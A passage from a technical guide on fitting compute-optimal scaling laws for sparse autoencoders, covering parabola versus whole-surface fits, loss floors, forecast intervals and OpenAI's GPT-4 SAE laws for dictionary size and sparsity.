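where L* is the lowest loss on the contour. A parabola can match the x² term but not the x³ term. When α and β are equal, the x³ term vanishes and the curve is symmetric. When α is larger, the loss climbs more steeply towards small dictionaries than towards large ones. The parabola has to be symmetric, so its lowest point shifts towards larger dictionaries to compensate. A wider range of sizes makes the shift bigger, since x³ grows faster than x².

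Compute enters this expression only through s, which stretches the curve vertically without moving its minimum. If the team samples sizes in the same pattern around each minimum, the estimate is off by the same factor at every budget. On logarithmic axes, this shifts the fitted line up or down without changing its slope, so the error affects the intercept but not the exponent.

For 15 evenly spaced sizes from 1/R to R times the optimum, the leading term gives a shift of about 0.114(α − β)(ln R)² in ln n. This reproduces the 2.9% error for Chinchilla's exponents at R = 8. With the SAE constants used above, α and β differ by only 0.009, and the same range would move the best dictionary size by about 0.4%, so unequal exponents are a minor concern for that SAE family. Nobody has shown that the exponents are as close for other layers, models or sparsities. Czech and colleagues list several published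 pairs, from language models and other domains, that differ by a factor of two or more.

### Sampling around the wrong centre

A team does not know the best size before the sweep, so it has to guess where to centre the sizes it trains. Czech and colleagues simulated a wrong guess by centring the runs on each contour at three times the true best number of tokens. They used the surface with equal exponents so that asymmetry could not contribute to the error. With runs from 1/8 to 8 times the centre, the procedure recommended 419 billion tokens at 10^24 FLOPs, 2.6% more than the correct 408 billion.

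The estimate moves towards the centre of the sampled range because the curve is steeper than a parabola far from its minimum. A narrow range makes this error worse because it may contain few points near the true minimum. But narrowing the range is also the way to reduce the error from unequal exponents, which makes a sweep harder to plan. A constant offset again changes only the intercept.

The error is greater when the offset changes with compute. Czech and colleagues started with a correctly centred range at the lowest budget and let the centre drift to three times the true optimum at the highest. The estimated minima were off by a different factor at each budget, which made the slope of the fitted line, and so the exponent, wrong. The resulting error grows as the line is extrapolated further. When the drift was combined with exponents that differed by a factor of three, the recommended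 number of tokens was off by up to about 35%.

An SAE team can cause this drift by training the same list of dictionary sizes at every budget. Suppose it trains the five sizes in the worked contour, from 32,000 to 512,000 latents, at 2 × 10^17, 2 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs. The middle size stays at 128,000 while the true optimum rises from 46,000 to 453,000. Parabolas fitted to noiseless losses from the same surface have their minima at about 49,000, 145,000 and 404,000. The estimate is too high at the lowest budget and too low at the highest, so the fitted exponent is 0.459 instead of 0.495. Extended to 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, the fitted line gives 3.4 million latents, 24% fewer than the 4.4 million at the surface's minimum.

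The simplest precaution is to test larger dictionary sizes as the budget grows, using the minima of the smaller-budget contours to centre the next range. If either side of the U has too few points, a few extra runs can fill it in.

Czech and colleagues found signs of off-centre and drifting samples in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek. They stress that these three studies are among the most careful scaling studies available.

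### The cost of choosing the wrong size

Czech and colleagues estimated the cost of the error for Llama 3. They extracted the data points from Meta's published plot, repeated the parabola fits and got the token exponent Meta had reported, 0.537. They then fitted a complete loss surface to the same points. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model, the optimal token count from the parabola method was about 60% higher than the one from the surface. If the surface is right, a run using the parabola method's allocation would waste 6.5% of its compute, meaning that the best allocation could reach the same loss with a budget 6.5% smaller. They estimated that the wasted compute would cost $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

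Both token counts are extrapolated from the same small runs, and Czech and colleagues did not train a model with either. The 60% is therefore a difference between two methods' estimates, though Czech and colleagues also traced much of it to specific faults in the data. When they removed runs far to one side of a minimum and budgets whose curves were too flat to locate one, the two methods nearly agreed. On an idealised surface with Llama 3's nearly equal exponents, a threefold drift wasted only 0.2% of the compute, so the real data must have contained larger distortions than the simulation did.

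A 60% error in tokens causes a much smaller error in loss because the contour is nearly flat at its lowest point. The expansion above has no term proportional to x, so the loss grows only with the square of the error. As a share of the reducible loss, the increase is about

αβx²/2

A dictionary twice the best size has x = 0.69. For the SAE constants, this raises the reducible loss by 5.6%. The normalised MSE rises only from 0.299 to 0.302, because 0.240 of it is irreducible. A dictionary 10% too large raises the normalised MSE by less than 0.0001.

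The waste looks larger when expressed as compute, because the loss falls so slowly with compute. Dividing the increase by the exponent of the compute frontier, αβ/(α + β), gives the approximate fraction of extra compute that would make up for the mistake:

(α + β)x²/2

For a dictionary twice the best size, the formula gives 23% and the exact surface gives 25%. For Llama 3, 60% too many tokens means x has a magnitude of 0.47. With Chinchilla's exponents, which sum to 0.62, the formula gives 6.8%, close to the published 6.5%.

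*A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* gives an example of a flat minimum. Its best model size grows from about 2.5 million parameters at 3 × 10^15 FLOPs to about 700 million at 10^19, while the number of training tokens per parameter falls from about 80 to 3 or 4. Yet a fixed rule of 20 tokens per parameter stayed within 1% of the lowest fitted loss over the whole range.

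A flat curve helps in predicting the loss but makes the best size hard to measure, because random variation between runs can hide the small loss differences between neighbouring sizes near the minimum. The curve also flattens as budgets rise, because its curvature is s(α + β) and s shrinks along with the reducible loss. With the SAE constants, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the curvature by 43%. The minimum is therefore hardest to locate at the largest budgets, which are closest to the run a team wants to plan. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, the coefficient of the squared term fell from 0.327 at 3 × 10^17 FLOPs to 0.099 at 10^19, and this flattening was the main source of uncertainty in the exponent.

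### Fitting the whole surface at once

The alternative to fitting parabolas is to fit the loss surface to all the runs together, which Hoffmann and colleagues called Approach 3. The surface has the right asymmetry built in, and the runs do not need to be centred on the minimum of each curve. This approach has a worse reputation than the parabola method because a search over five parameters at once can stop at a poor solution that depends on where the search started.

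Czech and colleagues traced the difficulty to A and B. In one noise-free example, the error near the best fit barely changed with A or B but changed greatly with the exponents α and β. It was about 3.5 × 10^11 times as sensitive in the steepest direction as in the flattest. An optimiser can therefore improve the exponents enough to meet its stopping rule before it has found accurate values for A and B.

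They avoid this with variable projection, which relies on the surface being linear in E, A and B once the exponents are fixed. For SAE runs, it works as follows.

1. Choose trial values of α and β.
2. For each run, compute n^−α and T^−β. The predicted loss is now E plus A times one known number and B times another.
3. Find the best E, A and B by ordinary linear least squares, which has an exact solution, and record the remaining squared error.
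4. Repeat for a grid of exponents, such as 32 values of each, then refine the best pair with a local optimiser.

The search has only two dimensions, and its steepest direction is about 11 times as steep as its flattest, down from 3.5 × 10^11 times. A grid of 1,024 points allows 32 values for each of two exponents, but only four for each of five parameters. Czech and colleagues also describe a version that forces E, A and B to be non-negative, since a negative loss floor would make no sense. Koriagin and colleagues used essentially the same approach for the SAE surface above, solving for the three linear constants at each trial set of nonlinear ones.

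On noise-free data, variable projection recovered all five constants to within about 10^−7 percent. Czech and colleagues then added noise to a surface with very unequal exponents and drifting centres, and repeated each fit 256 times under 36 combinations of noise level, number of budgets and number of runs. The worst error in the exponent for model size was 716% with parabolas, 296% with a direct fit from a single random starting point, 44% with the direct fit that Hoffmann's team used, and 34% with variable projection. Variable projection was typically about as accurate as the carefully initialised direct fits, so its benefit over them is mainly reliability and simplicity.

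Parabola fits have no bias when the surface has equal exponents and the runs are perfectly centred, but even then their exponent estimates had about eight times the variance of those from surface fits. The parabola method estimates three numbers for every budget and keeps only the location of each minimum, while a surface fit uses all the losses to estimate five constants shared across budgets. An SAE team might therefore get the same precision from a much smaller sweep by fitting a surface.

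With a fitted surface, runs also do not have to lie exactly on a contour. The team can include earlier runs with unusual combinations of dictionary size and amount of training data, provided they used the same sparsity and training settings.

All of these tests generated their data from the surface that the method then fitted, which gave it an advantage it may not have on real data. Fitting a parabola assumes only that the loss curve is a smooth U near its minimum, whereas fitting a surface assumes that the same formula holds at every size and budget. Hoffmann and colleagues ran into this problem with their direct fit, which gave a best size of 40 billion parameters for the budget at which they trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They attributed the lower estimate to curvature in how the best size grew with compute, which their other two methods reflected less strongly. The surface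 also fitted their low-compute runs less well than their larger ones.

An SAE team can check for the same problem by leaving out its highest-compute contour, fitting the surface to the rest and comparing the predicted losses with the measured ones. If the errors are consistently positive at the smallest and largest dictionaries and negative in the middle, the formula has the wrong shape, and a more precise fitting method will not help. The team can also draw the parabolas without new training runs. A large gap between the best sizes from the two methods is a reason to add runs around the minimum before the final run.

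## Extrapolating the lowest loss to larger budgets

The line through the best dictionary sizes gives the dictionary size to use in a larger run. A second curve, the compute frontier L(C), is fitted to the lowest loss on each contour and predicts that run's reconstruction loss.

### From contour minima to a curve

The fitted parabola L = p(log n)² + q log n + r has a minimum of r − q²/(4p). This is a better estimate than the lowest measured loss, because the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to fall below the true minimum. The fit also averages out some of the noise. If five evenly spaced runs each have a random error of 0.003, the fitted minimum has an error of about 0.002.

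The shape of the frontier follows from the loss surface L(n,T) = E + A/n^α + B/T^β. At every minimum αA/n^α = βB/T^β, so the data term is always α/β times the width term, and the reducible loss is

(α + β)/β · A/n*^α

The best size n* grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Raising that to the power −α gives

L(C) = E + aC^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the same exponent for language models. It can be written as 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, so γ is smaller than both α and β, and half their value when they are equal. Loss falls more slowly with compute than with latents or tokens alone because each increase in compute has to be split between more latents and more tokens.

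The constants that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1 8B give γ = 0.241, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.241, or 0.574. On the worked contour at 2 × 10^18 FLOPs, the lowest loss was 0.299, of which 0.059 was reducible. At 2 × 10^19 FLOPs the reducible part is 0.034 and the total is 0.274.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Best dictionary size | Training tokens | Reducible loss | Lowest normalised MSE |
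|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^17 | 46,000 | 89 million | 0.103 | 0.343 |
| 2 × 10^18 | 145,000 | 283 million | 0.059 | 0.299 |
| 2 × 10^19 | 453,000 | 905 million | 0.034 | 0.274 |
| 2 × 10^20 | 1.4 million | 2.9 billion | 0.019 | 0.259 |
| 2 × 10^21 | 4.4 million | 9.3 billion | 0.011 | 0.251 |

Most of these sizes are outside the range that Koriagin and colleagues trained, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and is not a reliable forecast. It also leaves out the subject model's forward pass.

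A team can fit L(C) to the minima alone or derive it from a surface fitted to all the runs. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for high-energy physics, describes fitting the minima as the most robust choice and the one that needs the least compute. But that fit predicts the loss only for runs with the best allocation of compute. A team that wants to train a smaller dictionary for longer, perhaps because it will take less compute to use, needs the surface.

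The parabola method supplies enough information to rebuild the surface. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) shows that if the best size grows as C^a, then α = γ/a and β = γ/(1 − a). For the Llama SAEs, γ = 0.2407 and a = 0.4953 give the original α = 0.486 and β = 0.477. The lowest losses alone determine only γ, which many pairs of α and β could produce.

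### OpenAI's law for GPT-4 activations

The best-known frontier for SAEs comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained TopK autoencoders on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Their law is

L = 0.09 + 0.056 C^−0.084

where L is normalised MSE and C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. Their plot covers budgets from roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of that amount, and dictionaries from about ten thousand latents to more than ten million. The smallest SAEs were off the trend. The constant 0.09 is the floor that substantially improved their fit.

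Gao and colleagues aimed for the lowest error reachable with the available compute, whether or not training had converged. They swept learning rates on small SAEs and extrapolated the trend to large ones. The best learning rate for this goal was about four times the best one for training to convergence. They also kept a running average of the weights, which usually helps but is worse than the current weights early in training. To measure the lowest reachable error, they therefore used whichever version had the lower validation loss.

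The larger SAEs on GPT-4 needed gradient clipping, a cap on the size of each update, to stay stable at high learning rates. Clipping substantially changed the frontier, L(C), but not the converged loss, and batch size had a similar effect. A team that reuses the 0.084 with a different optimiser setup may therefore get the wrong curve, even on the same activations.

The exponent for OpenAI's SAEs is about a third of the 0.241 for the Llama SAEs. By a formula in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026), halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute, where γ is the exponent. That is 18 times the compute for the Llama SAEs and about 3,800 times for OpenAI's.

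Comparing the exponents alone is misleading because the two fits have different floors. The floor is 0.09 in OpenAI's law and 0.240 in the Llama surface, so OpenAI's law has more reducible loss left to remove. A tenfold increase in compute lowers OpenAI's loss from 0.237 to 0.211 when it starts from 10^−5, and lowers the Llama loss from 0.299 to 0.274 when it starts from the worked contour. The two reductions are almost the same size, even though the Llama exponent is nearly three times OpenAI's.

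### What the floor changes

To see how leaving out the floor affects a forecast, we can draw a pure power law through the values of OpenAI's law at 10^−9 and 10^−5, near the two ends of the plotted range, and extend it.

| Compute (fraction of GPT-4 pretraining) | OpenAI's law | Pure power law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0% |
| 10^−7 | 0.307 | 0.312 | +2% |
| 10^−5 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0% |
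| 10^−4 | 0.211 | 0.207 | −2% |
| 10^−3 | 0.190 | 0.181 | −5% |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.120 | −18% |

Within the fitted range, the curves differ by at most about 2%, which noise between runs could hide. They are still close after a tenfold extrapolation, but the gap is large at the compute used for GPT-4, 100,000 times beyond the range.

Even the 5% gap at 10^−3 matters if the team is deciding how much compute to buy. Under OpenAI's law, reaching the power law's predicted loss of 0.181 would take 3.2 times as much compute.

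The gap grows because the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is γ times the reducible share of the loss. Under OpenAI's law, that share falls from 78% at 10^−9 to 62% at 10^−5 and 38% at 1, so the slope falls from 0.066 to 0.052 and 0.032. The pure power law's slope stays at 0.059.

How far a team can safely extrapolate a fit that omits the floor therefore depends on how close the loss already is to the floor. For the Llama SAEs, the floor makes up 88% of the lowest loss at 2 × 10^19 FLOPs. A pure power law through the losses at 2 × 10^17 and 2 × 10^19 predicts 0.245 at 2 × 10^20, while the surface gives 0.259. After only a tenfold extrapolation, the power law therefore predicts about twice as much improvement as the surface. At 2 × 10^21, it predicts 0.219, which is below the floor.

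Fits to real SAEs show the same effect on the exponent. Zaher and colleagues fitted loss against dictionary size with and without a floor at three layers of Gemma 2 2B, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs with 50 active latents. With a floor, the width exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 at all three layers. Without one, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, and the layers with the largest floors had the lowest values. Most of the variation in the no-floor exponents came from the floors rather than from differences in how quickly extra latents reduce the reducible error.

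*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a similar result for six Pythia language models. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and raised the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold. The paper also warns against subtracting an estimated floor and then fitting a straight line to the remainder. Near the floor the remainder is small, so a slight error in the estimate bends the line.

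A curve with a floor has three constants, so fitting it requires SAEs of at least three widths. Most layers in Gemma Scope have only two, which are shared across the whole model. Zaher and colleagues therefore fitted floors only at the six layers with enough usable widths, three in each of two models. They compared the curve with a floor to three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws and a curve with a gradual bend, using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. The curve with a floor scored best at five of the six layers.

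Curves with more constants are hard to justify with a small sweep. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) analyses a seven-constant curve with three power-law terms and a floor. Over a narrow range of scales, many combinations of those constants produce almost the same losses, so the data cannot distinguish between them. The paper recommends either widening the range or using a single power law with three constants.

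The floor of 0.09 in Gao and colleagues' compute law is safer to treat as a constant that improves the fit over the measured budgets than as a prediction of the best possible SAE's loss. They also fitted a law to the converged losses of their GPT-4 SAEs, and its floor is 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.16 with 512. Both are well above 0.09. No amount of compute can take an SAE below its converged loss, so the two laws cannot both be right at very large scales for any number of active latents in that range.

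### Fitting the three constants

A team can fit L(C) with variable projection, searching only over the exponent γ. *More Than Seeing* (2026), a study of models trained on images and text, tries evenly spaced values of γ from 0.01 to 0.60. It discards any that give a negative amplitude or predicted loss, then keeps the one with the smallest squared error in log loss.

The error measure affects the answer because it determines how much each budget counts. Squared error in the loss treats a miss of 0.003 the same at every budget. Squared error in the logarithm of the loss depends on the relative size of the miss, so a miss of 0.003 at a loss of 0.237 counts three times as much as the same miss at 0.409. Using the logarithm therefore gives more weight to the larger budgets, which are closest to the run the team wants to predict.

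Which version is statistically better depends on the noise. Czech and colleagues examined six isoFLOP experiments on language models and found no strong evidence that noise changed with the budget, which favours plain squared error. Hoffmann and colleagues instead applied a Huber loss to log predictions. This squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so one failed run distorts the fit less. In a small sweep, it can also give too little weight to the largest-budget contour, which can look like an outlier when the loss is really starting to flatten. Refitting with a second error measure takes little compute, and if the forecast changes a lot, it depends on one or two points.

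### Why the floor and exponent are hard to separate

With three budgets spaced tenfold apart, the constants have an exact solution. Each step down in loss should be smaller than the last by a factor of 10^γ. In the Llama example, the steps are 0.0437 and 0.0251, a ratio of 1.74, so γ = 0.241. If the steps keep shrinking at this rate, the loss approaches the floor of 0.240.

To show how sensitive the constants are to small errors in the loss, the table repeats the calculation with only the middle loss moved by 0.002. This is the error expected in a fitted minimum when each run is off by 0.003.

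| Loss at 2 × 10^18 | Fitted exponent | Fitted floor | Forecast at 2 × 10^20 | Forecast at 2 × 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.297 | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.262 | 0.253 |
| 0.299 | 0.24 | 0.240 | 0.259 | 0.246 |
| 0.301 | 0.19 | 0.224 | 0.256 | 0.237 |

A steeper exponent comes with a higher floor, and the two changes nearly cancel over the measured budgets. They still cancel fairly well at ten times the largest budget, where the forecasts differ by 0.006, but at a thousand times the largest budget the forecasts differ by 0.016. Reporting separate error bars for the exponent and the floor, as if the two were independent, would make the forecast at ten times the largest budget look much less certain than it is.

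Poor hyperparameter tuning causes errors that more runs will not average out. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to language models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 hyperparameter settings at each scale, and they needed 256 to fit an accurate one. Small models were also harder to tune. About 8% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

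If SAEs behave the same way, losses on the smallest contours will tend to be too high. The resulting error depends on which curve is fitted. Raising only the first loss in the Llama example by 0.005 makes the descent look steeper, so a pure power law predicts too low a loss for a large run. With a curve that includes a floor, the sharper bend raises the estimated floor from 0.240 to 0.247 and the forecast at 2 × 10^22 from 0.246 to 0.251. This is a reason to refit without the smallest budget, especially since Gao and colleagues found that their smallest SAEs were off the trend.

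### Putting an interval on the forecast

The delta method is one way to account for the correlation, and *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) applies it to extrapolated points. The method calculates how much the forecast would change if each constant changed slightly, then combines these sensitivities with the variances and covariances of the constants to give a standard error for the forecast.

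Suppose a team measures the lowest loss at five budgets, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, with a random error of 0.002 in each measurement. With the Llama constants, the standard error of the predicted loss is about 0.005 at ten times the largest budget and 0.007 at a hundred times. The standard error of the estimated floor is about 0.015. These figures were calculated for this example and are not published results.

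A 95% interval multiplies the standard error by a factor from Student's t-distribution, and that factor is large when there are few budgets. Fitting three constants to five losses leaves two degrees of freedom, which gives a factor of 4.3 and a forecast of 0.259 ± 0.020 at 2 × 10^20 FLOPs. The improvement the team hopes for, from 0.274 to 0.259, is smaller than the ±0.020 uncertainty. With four budgets the factor is 12.7, and with three the fit leaves no degrees of freedom for estimating the noise.

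Repeating some runs with different random seeds helps, because it measures the noise directly. If the team knows the noise level well, the factor drops to about 2 and the interval to ± 0.009. Fitting the surface also helps, though it requires a stronger assumption about the shape of the whole surface. Five budgets with five runs each give 25 losses to fit five constants, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom and a factor of 2.1.

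Bootstrapping gives an interval without the delta method's linear approximation. It involves refitting the curve to many artificial versions of the data and measuring the spread of the results. *M3* (2026), which fits a loss surface to models of financial markets, does this with 20 runs. It keeps the model sizes and token counts fixed and generates new losses from the errors of the original fit. After 2,000 repetitions, the 90% interval was 0.281 to 0.485 for the size exponent and 5.07 to 5.53 for the floor. A fit that left out the largest model, with 1.27 billion parameters, still predicted that model's losses with an average error of 0.53%, so forecasts over a short distance can be precise even when the constants are uncertain.

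The intervals in *M3* assume that the formula is correct. They also leave out variation between repeated runs, because each combination of size and data has only one run.

Runs on the same contour may share errors, for example from a learning rate poorly suited to that budget. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a study of language models that reuse their layers, handles this by resampling whole groups of runs that share a budget and an architecture. An SAE team could resample whole contours, but this works poorly with few contours. With five, about one resample in ten contains only one or two different budgets, too few to fit three constants.

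The same study refits its law separately to the low-budget and high-budget halves of its data. The main exponent was 0.44 in one half and 0.49 in the other, both inside the interval from the full fit. A clear drift between halves would mean that the curve was changing within the measured range and that the interval from a single fit was too narrow.

The choice of runs limits what any of these methods can recover. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that surface fits become unstable when every model has the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, because size and data then rise together. The best allocations for the Llama SAEs nearly have this problem, with between 1,900 and 2,100 training tokens per latent at every budget from 2 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. A team that saves only its best run from each contour can still fit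 L(C), but it loses the runs needed to estimate the width and data terms separately.

### Testing the forecast on held-out budgets

Leaving the largest contour out of the fit and predicting its minimum can reveal that the curve has the wrong shape, which an interval cannot do. Zhao and Ren also recommend looking for a trend in the remaining errors. If the losses rise further above the curve as budgets grow, the slope or the floor is changing.

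If the budgets in a sweep are spaced tenfold apart, holding out the largest-budget curve tests only a tenfold extrapolation. That provides little support for a forecast at 100 times the sweep's largest budget. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for extrapolation methods, sets its target at 20 times the largest budget available for fitting. It uses models whose losses are already known, so it can score each method's prediction against the measured loss.

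A much longer extrapolation succeeded in particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a loss surface to models trained with at most 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, then predicts the losses of five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times as much compute. The largest error was 0.66% and the average was 0.26%. The sweep used for the fit was more thorough than most SAE sweeps, covering ten budgets and 136 combinations of budget and model size, with a search over learning rates and seeds for each combination.

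The choice of formula can affect prediction error more than the distance of the extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) predicts the losses of 112 high-compute language-model runs from runs that used less compute. Near the best allocation of compute between model size and data, Hoffmann and colleagues' additive surface had an average error of 3.47%, while a surface in which model size and data interact had an error of 0.88%. A simple power law fitted only to runs with a similar ratio of tokens to parameters had an error of 0.77%, although it could not predict the loss at other allocations. This favours fitting the minima directly when a team needs only the lowest loss. At a loss of 0.259, an error of 3.47% would be about 0.009, which is more than half the improvement from the last tenfold increase in compute.

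No laboratory appears to have published a comparison between the loss predicted for a large SAE from small runs and the loss it then measured. Koriagin and colleagues predicted loss at held-out budgets and widths, but their largest SAE had 128,000 latents. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) plots predicted against actual loss for SAEs with about 32,000 and 65,000 latents. Both sizes were in the data used to fit the curve, so the plot doesn't test how well the curve predicts new runs.

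OpenAI came closest to testing a predicted loss on a large SAE. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, but they did not have enough compute to train it to convergence. They plotted its best checkpoint beside their law for converged losses but left it out of the fit. Any gap between the checkpoint and the law could come from unfinished training or from an error in the law. Outsiders cannot check the run against the compute law either, because that law is expressed in units of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Anthropic published no predicted loss for its SAE with 34 million latents.

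## Fitting dictionary size, sparsity and data together

The compute frontier L(C) does not cover cases where a team trains a small dictionary until it stops improving, doubles the number of active latents, or reuses stored activations. Predicting the loss in these cases requires a formula with dictionary size, sparsity and data as separate variables. No published formula appears to include all three. Gao and colleagues fitted size and sparsity together for SAEs trained to convergence, and Koriagin and colleagues fitted size and data together at one sparsity.

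### Training to convergence

Gao and colleagues measured the converged loss L(n) by training each SAE until its loss had almost stopped falling, regardless of how much compute this took. They treat L(n) as a bound on how well an SAE with n latents can reconstruct activations when trained with their method.

They call the frontier "arguably unprincipled" as a target for SAEs because the useful part of an SAE is its latents, and its reconstructions have little use. A language model's loss, by contrast, measures its predictions, which are what people want from it. In practice, they would choose a number of tokens between the compute-optimal number and the number needed for convergence.

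The number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.6 on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. An SAE with ten times as many latents needs about 4.0 times as many tokens on GPT-2 small and 4.5 times as many on GPT-4. Both exponents are noisy because convergence time also depends on the learning rate, which the team varied only in coarse steps. In one sweep, the same dictionary took 7.9 billion tokens to converge at one learning rate and 2.0 billion at another. SAEs on the early layers of GPT-2 small also needed noticeably more tokens than those on later layers.

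Much of the growth in training time may come from the learning rate. The highest learning rate at which training still converged fell as 1/√n. If the number of steps is inversely proportional to the learning rate, this alone would make training time grow as n^0.5.

Gao and colleagues argue that the number of tokens to convergence, T, cannot keep growing this slowly. Each token gives a gradient to only k latents, so the average latent learns from kT/n tokens. If T grows as n^0.65, that number shrinks as n^−0.35. Between 131,072 latents and 16.8 million, the dictionary grows 128-fold but T grows only 23-fold, so the average latent learns from 18% as many tokens. In a large enough dictionary, it would have almost no tokens to learn from. The exponent must therefore rise to about 1, and a team that extrapolates the 0.65 too far will stop a large run too early.

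### OpenAI's law for size and sparsity

For the converged losses on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a law with six coefficients. Zaher and colleagues rearrange it into a power law with a floor, in which all three constants depend on k:

L(n,k) = A(k)/n^α(k) + E(k)

A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k)

α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

E(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

A(k) sets the size of the reducible loss, and α(k) is the width exponent. The coefficient 0.042 makes the loss fall faster with dictionary size when more latents are active. E(k) is the floor, which drops by about 6% each time k doubles. In practice, the loss falls as k rises. The positive 0.26 alone would increase the error, but the 0.042 term outweighs it in any dictionary with more than about 490 latents.

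With 32 active latents (k = 32), A is 1.49, α is 0.163 and E is 0.199. A dictionary of 131,072 latents then has a reducible loss of 1.49/131,072^0.163, or 0.220, and a total loss of 0.419. With 16.8 million latents, the reducible loss is 0.100 and the total is 0.299. The table gives the same calculation for other values of k.

| Active latents | Width exponent | Floor | Loss at 131,072 latents | Loss at 16.8 million latents |
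|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.419 | 0.299 |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.374 | 0.261 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.336 | 0.231 |
| 256 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.302 | 0.207 |
| 512 | 0.279 | 0.157 | 0.272 | 0.187 |

The SAEs in OpenAI's plot of this law have fewer than a million latents, so the last column is an extrapolation.

Sparsity has a large effect compared with dictionary size. Doubling k from 32 to 64 at 131,072 latents lowers the loss by as much as quadrupling the dictionary at k = 32. Halving the reducible loss takes about 71 times as many latents at k = 32, but only 12 times as many at k = 512. A forecast fitted at one k therefore has both the wrong level and the wrong slope for a run at another k.

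*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) provides some independent evidence for the steeper slope. It fits separate power laws to SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. As the number of active latents increased from 16 to 64, the width exponent rose from 0.13 to 0.17 for machine-learning abstracts and from 0.12 to 0.15 for astronomy abstracts. However, these fits have no floor, and a floor that drops as k rises would produce some of the same steepening.

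### Where the law fails

The law holds only when k is much smaller than d, the length of the activation vector. With d independent directions active at once, an SAE can rebuild any vector exactly, so the loss should reach zero as k approaches d. But the formula still gives a floor of 0.12 at 10,000 active latents, even though that many independent directions could perfectly reconstruct any vector with 10,000 coordinates.

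Gao and colleagues saw the trends break on GPT-2 small, where d is 768. From about 256 active latents per token, and especially at 512, many of the SAEs' latents were active on a large share of tokens. They suggest that the SAE becomes more like principal component analysis, which reconstructs every vector from the same few directions, the ones that explain the most variance. An SAE that uses the same directions on nearly every token gains little from a larger dictionary.

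The loss at k = 512 therefore became much less sensitive to dictionary size. A law with the same form as the GPT-4 fit predicts the opposite, because its width exponent keeps rising with k. The GPT-4 fit includes SAEs with 512 active latents, so the limit depends on the subject model as well as k. A team working with a small model should check that the loss still depends on dictionary size at the largest k it plans to use.

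### Two floors for the same activations

The joint law's floor stays above 0.15 for every k up to 512, so different sparsities in that range can't explain the compute frontier's floor of 0.09.

Gao and colleagues do not give the number of active latents for the frontier, but the losses suggest that it was well above 32. At the top of the plotted range, 10^−5 of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the frontier loss is 0.237. According to the joint law, an SAE with 32 active latents would need about six billion latents to reach that loss, even at convergence. An SAE with 16.8 million latents would need about 110 active. Either the frontier SAEs had at least that many active latents, or the joint law overestimates the loss of SAEs with large dictionaries.

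The compute at which the two laws conflict depends on k, the number of active latents. The frontier drops below the joint law's floor for k = 128 at about 0.5% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, or about 540 times the largest plotted budget. It drops below the floor for k = 512 at about 11% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The trade-off between floor and exponent affects OpenAI's frontier too. If we raise its floor from 0.09 to 0.157 and its exponent from 0.084 to 0.124, the new curve matches the published one at compute values of 10^−9 and 10^−5. The new floor is the joint law's value at k = 512. Halfway between those compute values on a logarithmic scale, the curves differ by about 2.5%. At 10^−3, a hundred times beyond the plotted range, the new curve predicts a loss of 0.202 and the published one predicts 0.190.

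The joint law's floors are extrapolations too. At 131,072 latents and k = 32, more than half of the loss is still reducible, so the floor has to be inferred from how the curve bends. Zaher and colleagues describe the floor as variance that no dictionary can capture at a given sparsity, but Gao and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily large SAE could reconstruct its input perfectly.

Converged runs are still a useful check on a frontier forecast. If the predicted loss for a large run is lower than the predicted converged loss for the same dictionary size and sparsity, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. A team can check for this before starting the run.

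### Separating unique activations from repeated ones

The loss surface L(n,T) used in earlier sections treats every training token as new. Koriagin and colleagues fitted this surface in a study of how many different activations an SAE needs when each is reused several times in training to save storage.

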